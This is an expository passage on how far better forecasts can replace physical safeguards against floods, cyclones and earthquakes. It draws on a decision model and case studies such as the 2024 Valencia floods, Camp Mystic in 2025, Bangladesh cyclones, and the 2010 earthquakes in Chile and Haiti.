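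If changes are free, the decision-maker can choose afresh each period and needs to know only about that period. If changes are extremely expensive, it is best to leave the existing level almost unchanged. Between these extremes, the best choice is a weighted average of the existing level and the expected future needs, and the weights on those needs shrink by the same factor with each period ahead.

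For example, suppose α is 3 and the decision-maker values each period 5% less than the one before. Millner and Heyen consider this α fairly large, because the decision-maker then follows only about a tenth of the variation in θ. Under their formula, each weight is about 55% of the previous one, so a need ten periods ahead counts for only 0.2% as much as a current need.

Millner and Heyen compared lead times by giving the decision-maker a fixed total amount of forecast accuracy to divide among them. The decision-maker put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those more than ten periods ahead, even when changes were very expensive and the distant future was much more uncertain. A good short-range forecast can correct an earlier long-range one before most of the damage is done. When Millner and Heyen left out this effect, long-range accuracy often seemed more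 valuable.

"Short-range" here depends on how often new forecasts arrive. Four periods are four days for a reservoir operator with daily forecasts, but 20 years for a coastal town that reviews its sea defences every five years using new sea-level projections. The fixed total of accuracy is only a way to compare benefits, since improving a four-day forecast may be much easier or harder than improving a ten-day one.

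The formula assigns the same loss to an embankment one metre too high as to one a metre too low, but in a real flood the low one is usually far worse. Millner and Heyen acknowledge that their results describe a symmetric case, and that information about some conditions could matter more than their model implies.

The result also doesn't apply to choices that people can't revise. Millner and Heyen give the example of planting, because a farmer can't switch crops halfway through the season when the forecast changes. Choosing where to build a dam is a similar decision with much longer consequences. In the model, the decision-maker starts with an existing X and can adjust it gradually, but a dam can't be moved gradually. If changes are extremely expensive, the best choice in the model is to keep the existing X, which doesn't help a council decide where to put a dam it hasn't built yet. Better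 short-range forecasts will arrive every year after the dam is built, but too late to affect its location.

Before it builds, the council therefore needs a good estimate of the odds of various amounts of water over the next century, but it doesn't need the dates of the storms. Sometimes engineers can also make a choice easier to revise, for instance by giving an embankment a wide enough base that a later council could raise it, though this costs more at the start.

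The two-week limit on weather forecasts matters little for preventing harm when people can revise a decision every few days or when the decision depends only on long-run odds.

### Which safeguards could forecasting replace?

Forecasting is most likely to replace precautions that people now take all the time because they don't know which days will be dangerous. Suppose a reservoir operator keeps a fifth of the reservoir empty all winter to leave room for a flood. With reliable forecasts several days ahead, the operator could keep more water for the summer and release some before each large storm. This works because the operator can finish the release before the storm arrives, prevents nearly as much flood damage as with permanent empty space, and loses only some water if the storm misses. It would fail if the outlet were too small to release the water in time.

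Other safeguards have to be in place before any useful warning is possible, but better estimates could improve their size, their location or the order in which people build them. A third group has to work when a forecast fails or after people have acted on it.

| Safeguard | What better forecasting could do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Empty space in a reservoir all winter | Replace much of it | The operator can release water within the lead time |
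| Permanent closure of a road below a monitored slope | Replace it if the slope gives reliable signs | Closing the road takes minutes, and reopening it is easy |
| Emergency crews on standby all season | Replace some of them | Crews can travel to the area before a storm |
| Embankments and sea walls | Help to choose the height and when to raise it | Construction takes longer than any dated warning gives |
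| Strengthening old buildings | Help to choose which come first | A warning can save the occupants but not the building |
| A dam | Improve the estimate of long-run flows | Nobody can move it later |
| Cooling for a reactor after shutdown | Reduce how much it needs, but not replace it | The fuel stays hot after people have acted on the warning |
| Ductile frames in buildings | Nothing that would make them unnecessary | They protect people when the shaking is stronger than expected |

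A town can have both warnings and an embankment, but each reduces the value of the other. The river town's embankment lowers the average loss from a great flood to $100 million. If warnings still save 80% of that, perfect ones would cut the remaining yearly cost from $2 million to $0.8 million. The imperfect warnings would cut it only to $1.9 million, because each false alarm still costs $20 million. The town should then respond only to more certain warnings, or use a cheaper response, such as clearing only the streets nearest the embankment. If the $100 million leaves out drownings when water comes over the top, clearing those streets could be worth far more than calculated here.

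## What do past disasters show about warnings and safeguards?

In Spain in 2024 and in Texas in 2025, weather services warned of dangerous floods hours before most of the victims died. The forecasts were imperfect, but officials and others responsible for people's safety could have saved many lives by acting on them sooner.

### Valencia: a warning at breakfast, an alert after dark

On 29 October 2024, extreme rain over Spain killed 229 people in Valencia and eight elsewhere, according to Majorca Daily Bulletin's *A year on from the Valencia disaster* (2025). The cause was a "cold drop", a pool of cold air that breaks away from the main flow high in the atmosphere. Andreas Walter of the German Weather Service told DW that weather models can show a cold drop in advance, but forecasters often know only a few hours ahead where and how much rain will fall.

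The times below come from InSpain.news' *Valencia floods*, Orain (2025) and Safe Communities Portugal.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.36 a.m. | AEMET, Spain's weather service, issues a red warning, its highest level |
| 11.30 a.m. | The Poyo ravine overflows at Chiva, upstream of Valencia's southern suburbs |
| About 6.30 p.m. | Water starts to enter streets, houses and garages in several towns |
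| 7 to 8 p.m. | Most of the victims disappear |
| 8.11 p.m. | The regional government sends an alert to mobile phones |

The phone alert for the Valencia flood came after most of the victims had disappeared, even though a red warning had come almost 11 hours before water entered people's homes. The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, concluded from 60 relatives' testimonies that the lack of warnings may have caused an "overwhelming number of deaths". InSpain.news' *Valencia flood inquiry report raises fresh questions over what officials knew* reports that she said an alert at 5.20 p.m. could have been fully effective. Her conclusions are not a verdict, and Ara (2025) reports that the inquiry hadn't established whether the absence of the regional president, Carlos Mazón, delayed the alert.

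A more precise forecast might still have helped. The red warning was for rain over a large area, but the ravine carried water into some towns where it had hardly rained. The flow in the ravine had also dropped in the early afternoon before it surged. A good river model might have turned upstream rain readings into a warning for particular towns, though an official would still have had to send it.

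### Texas: a warning that reached phones but not cabins

On 4 July 2025, floods in the Texas Hill Country killed at least 135 people, including 28 at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) describes that night in detail. KSAT (2025) and ABC13 add the times of some later alerts.

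| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early afternoon, 3 July | The National Weather Service issues a Flood Watch that includes Kerr County, where the camp is |
| 1.14 a.m., 4 July | It issues a Flash Flood Warning that names Hunt, the community nearest the camp |
| Just after 3 a.m. | The camp's co-director, Dick Eastland, starts to evacuate the cabins |
| 3.35 a.m. | An upgraded warning tells people to move to higher ground |
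| 4.20 a.m. | The county sheriff first hears about the flooding |
| 4.22 a.m. | A firefighter asks the county to send its own phone alert |
| 5.01 a.m. | The county sends it |

The 1.14 a.m. warning automatically set off phones and weather radios, but the camp didn't allow phones in the cabins. Its written plan told campers to stay inside during a flood and wait for instructions. At least 39 adults, besides the teenage counsellors, could have helped with an evacuation, but nobody had given them a role in one. The committees concluded that until about 3 a.m. all the campers could have walked the short distance to higher ground.

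County officials did no better, and the committees describe them as "substantially absent from duty". The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the county judge, who heads emergency management, and the emergency coordinator told legislators they woke only when other officials tried to reach them.

The weather service issued only two flash flood warnings for the camp during its summer season between October 2007 and July 2025, so frequent false alarms don't explain the failure. From 2002 to 2007, there had been 34 summer warnings. In October 2007, the weather service began to warn smaller areas instead of whole counties, which probably explains much of the drop. With these more precise warnings, walking everyone uphill each time would have disrupted the campers' sleep on only two nights in almost 18 years.

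The same camp had flooded in July 1932, when the river at Hunt reached 11.2 metres, a record until 2025. The campers were eating lunch as the water approached, and the director sent them out of the back door and up a hill. The flood washed away at least three cabins. The director had no radar, but it was daytime and everyone was awake. In 2025, better prediction could have helped most by providing an accurate forecast the previous afternoon, which would have let the camp move its campers in daylight.

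### Bangladesh: warnings with somewhere to go

Bangladesh is the best-known case of warnings saving lives. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues report in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* that deaths fell from 500,000 in the 1970 cyclone to 4,234 in the 2007 one, a 118-fold drop. PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* puts the 1970 toll at 300,000, which would make the drop 71-fold.

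| Cyclone | Deaths in Bangladesh | Warnings and shelters |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000 to 500,000 | Many people distrusted warnings; few shelters |
| Gorky, 1991 | About 139,000 | Warnings reached people, but many lacked trust or a shelter |
| Sidr, 2007 | 3,400 to 4,200 | Large evacuation; about 1,500 shelters, and long embankments |

The 1991 cyclone most clearly separates the effect of forecasts from that of shelters. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* (Alam, 2026) cites research which found that the warnings went out successfully but that people distrusted them, feared robbery or had no shelter to go to. Haque and colleagues report that flooding also made three out of every five shelters unusable. Well over 100,000 people died despite the forecast because there were not enough usable shelters.

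Cyclone Nargis struck neighbouring Myanmar in May 2008, six months after Sidr, and left more than 140,000 people dead or presumed dead. International forecasters had warned of it several days ahead, but the government passed on the information poorly and delayed evacuations. The comparison with Sidr isn't exact, because Nargis hit a low, crowded river delta.

Shelters also depend on warnings, because families have to reach them before the sea floods the area. Haque and colleagues report that households with radios had lower death rates than those without, and that death rates could be twice as high where people had no sturdy building to shelter in. Neither comparison isolates the cause, because families with radios or brick houses also tend to be richer. Haque and colleagues say there was no scientific evidence on the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness programmes.

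Deaths also fell partly because the storms were different. Sidr's surge differed from Gorky's in duration, timing and place of landfall, and mangrove forests protected part of the coast. Alam notes that no Category 4 cyclone has made landfall in Bangladesh since Sidr, so the low death tolls of recent years don't show how well the system would work in another one.

People still avoid the shelters. Alam interviewed 362 heads of household aged over 59, and many preferred to stay at home or go to a strong building nearby. The sample doesn't represent younger people, but their answers support Alam's proposal to build stronger houses in the villages. A family in such a house would need less warning and wouldn't have to leave its property unguarded.

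### Where the 30% claim comes from

The United Nations' *Fast Facts* (2025) on early warning repeats a popular claim that 24 hours' notice of a hazard can cut economic damage by 30%. The World Meteorological Organization's *Early warning system* instead refers to a warning issued "within 24 hours", which, read literally, would include a warning one minute ahead.

PreventionWeb's *Are we stating the facts?* advises people not to use the figure, which it traces through a 2012 World Bank study to a 1970 American report. In that report, *Flood Warning Benefit Evaluation*, Day (1970) simulated floods in homes along the Susquehanna River and its tributaries in the eastern United States, rather than measuring what warnings had achieved in real floods. He assumed that every household had more than 24 hours' warning and moved everything it could out of the water's reach. Expected damage then fell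 by 30%, from $3.04 million to $2.12 million a year. With 12 to 24 hours' warning, it fell by 22%.

The savings were 51% in one part of Harrisburg but zero in the town of Carbondale, partly because residents there had already cleared many things from basements that often flooded. When Day assumed that only some households responded, the Harrisburg figure fell to 36%.

Day left out cars, shops, factories and loss of life, so his figure could be too low or too high for disasters in general. Hallegatte's *A cost effective solution to reduce disaster losses in developing countries* cites estimates for floods from 6% to more than 50%. It also cites a German study which found that movable contents account for about a third of flood damage in homes, 80% in manufacturing and 10% in infrastructure.

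The 30% figure is therefore more useful as a rough upper limit on what people in one river basin could save by moving their belongings than as evidence of what a typical warning achieves. Even perfect forecasts couldn't raise that limit much, since most of the remaining damage is to the houses themselves. In Day's simulation, sandbags, pumps and plastic sheets raised the savings to 39%, but they cost far more than moving belongings did.

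### Chile and Haiti: strong buildings and no prediction

Two earthquakes struck within seven weeks in 2010, and nobody predicted either.

| | Haiti, 12 January | Chile, 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Distance from the starting point to a large city | About 25 km to Port-au-Prince | About 100 km to Concepción |
| Local time | 4.53 p.m. | 3.34 a.m. |
| Building standards | No seismic code in force | Strict code that builders largely followed |
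| Deaths | Fewer than 90,000 to 316,000, depending on the estimate | About 525 |

The Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy as Haiti's (10^(1.5 × 1.8)) but killed roughly a hundredth as many people, even by the lowest estimates of Haiti's death toll. Chile had revised its building code after earlier earthquakes, and its law made a building's original owner liable for structural failures. One modern 15-storey block in Concepción toppled and killed eight people, but such collapses were rare.

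Building standards can't explain the whole difference. The Haitian fault lay much closer to a crowded capital, so the shaking weakened less before reaching it. Chile was about ten times richer per person, with better hospitals and rescue services. Its people had experienced great earthquakes in 1960 and 1985, while Port-au-Prince hadn't had a destructive one since the eighteenth century. The time of day also affected who was indoors and in what kind of building.

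In 2008, geologists told Haitian officials that the fault near the capital could produce an earthquake of about magnitude 7.2. Their estimate was close to the size of the earthquake that followed, but the country had neither the money nor the time to rebuild its capital.

In Chile, the safeguards worked better than the warnings. The navy cancelled its tsunami warning while waves were still striking the coast, and more than 150 people died in the tsunami. Many others survived because they ran uphill as soon as the shaking stopped, without waiting for an official warning.

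### How safeguards can increase the damage

An embankment can make people less safe. Once it stops the frequent small floods, the dangerous land behind it looks safe and people build there. Geographers call this the levee effect. According to Day's report, American flood damage was rising by the 1960s despite a large federal programme of flood defences.

Suppose that 100 houses in the river town flood once every 20 years, an average of five flooded houses a year. An embankment cuts the frequency to once in 200 years, so the average falls to half a house a year. If the council then lets people build another 900 houses there, the average returns to five. Floods are now rarer, but each one floods 1,000 houses, and few residents remember the last one. The new residents gain somewhere to live, so the embankment may still be worthwhile, but it no longer reduces the average damage.

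In 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle described another way for protection to fail, which they called highly optimised tolerance. In one example, a designer places firebreaks in a forest based on where sparks usually fall. The forest then yields more timber than one without such a design, because most fires stay small. But a fire that starts where the designer expected hardly any sparks can burn a huge area, because there are few firebreaks to stop it.

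A small calculation shows the trade-off. The town has $4 million to spend on two embankments, one along the river and one along a creek. Suppose that if r million dollars go to one side, a flood from that side causes $100 million/r of damage. If a share p of floods come from the river, the average damage is lowest when

(spending on the river)/(spending on the creek) = √(p/(1 − p)).

| How the council divides the money | Damage if the river floods ($ million) | Damage if the creek floods ($ million) | Average if the assumed share is right ($ million) |
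|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| For 90% of floods from the river | 33 | 100 | 40 |
| For 99% of floods from the river | 28 | 274 | 30 |

If the river causes 99% of the floods, the last design is by far the best. But if it causes only 90% and the council believes 99%, the average damage is $52 million, slightly more than if the council had ignored the odds and split the money equally. The council could limit the damage from such a mistake by setting a minimum height for both embankments, though this would slightly raise the average damage if the council's estimate is right.

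### Would people rely too much on a good forecaster?

A better forecaster would tempt the council to choose the most specialised design, because the source of the next flood would seem predictable. If the forecaster really is better, average losses will fall. But after decades of accurate forecasts, the council may treat 99% as certainty and let the creek embankment decay.

Experiments by psychologists have found that people can rely too much on automated advice. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, these students noticed it 59% of the time, while students without the aid noticed 97% of the same problems. A student in a short experiment has less at stake than an emergency manager, so the effect may be larger or smaller for emergency managers.

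Three minutes after the earthquake of March 2011, Japan's meteorological agency forecast tsunami waves of 3 metres for two of the worst-hit prefectures and 6 metres for a third. It soon raised these estimates, but power cuts prevented many people from hearing the new ones. Some who had heard "3 metres" trusted their sea walls and stayed where they were, and the waves went far over the walls. The agency has since stopped giving heights in its first warnings for the very largest earthquakes. It now describes the expected tsunami as "huge", which is less precise but gives people no figure to compare with the height of their sea wall.

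Distrust of warnings can also be dangerous. Hallegatte notes that New Orleans had evacuated unnecessarily for hurricanes in 1998 and 2004, which made it harder to persuade people to leave before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. A superintelligence might earn more trust, but that trust could make a rare missed disaster more harmful. A town could guard against this by holding evacuation drills and maintaining its embankments to a minimum standard, even if the system has never been wrong.

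### A barrier and reservoirs that use forecasts

The Maeslant barrier in the Netherlands combines a forecast with a physical safeguard. Its two floating gates, each about 210 metres long, normally rest in docks beside the shipping channel to Rotterdam. A computer closes them when it predicts that the water at Rotterdam will rise to 3 metres above the Dutch reference level. Without a forecast, engineers would have to either keep the channel closed, which would block Europe's busiest port, or wait until the water was already high. The barrier entered service in 1997, and in December 2023 a storm triggered an automatic closure at that threshold for the first time.

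If the water-level forecast for Rotterdam's storm surge barrier is too high, the gates close unnecessarily, delaying ships and trapping water from the Rhine behind them. A forecast that is too low lets the sea in, and the city has to rely on its dikes. The Dutch built the barrier partly to avoid raising dikes through built-up areas, so they deliberately accepted a smaller safety margin there and rely on forecasts instead.

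Better prediction would give ships more notice and avoid some unnecessary closures, but the barrier could still fail to close. Dutch planners have assumed that this will happen about once in 100 attempts. If a storm requires closure once every ten years, the sea will get past the barrier about once every 1,000 years, even with perfect forecasts. Reducing that risk would take more reliable machinery or higher dikes.

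Reservoir operators can rely on forecasts with less risk if they keep some space in reserve. At Lake Mendocino in California, rules from the 1950s required operators to release winter floodwater whether or not another storm was coming. They did so after heavy rain in December 2012, and the next year's drought left the lake very low. In a trial that began in 2019, operators could keep some floodwater as long as forecasters saw no large storm approaching. By the end of the first winter, the lake held almost a fifth more water than it would have under the old rules. Operators could fill only part of the space reserved for floods, so most of it would still have been empty if forecasters had missed a storm.

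Ignoring forecasts can also go wrong. In January 2011, engineers at Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, Australia, based their releases on rain that had already fallen. As the reservoir filled, they had to release large amounts of water while the city was flooding. In 2019, a court found that they should have taken account of forecast rain and released water earlier, but in 2021 an appeal court overturned the ruling against the dam's operator. The choice was difficult because an early release would certainly have flooded bridges and roads downstream, while the forecast rain might never have come. A more reliable forecast would have made an early release easier to justify.
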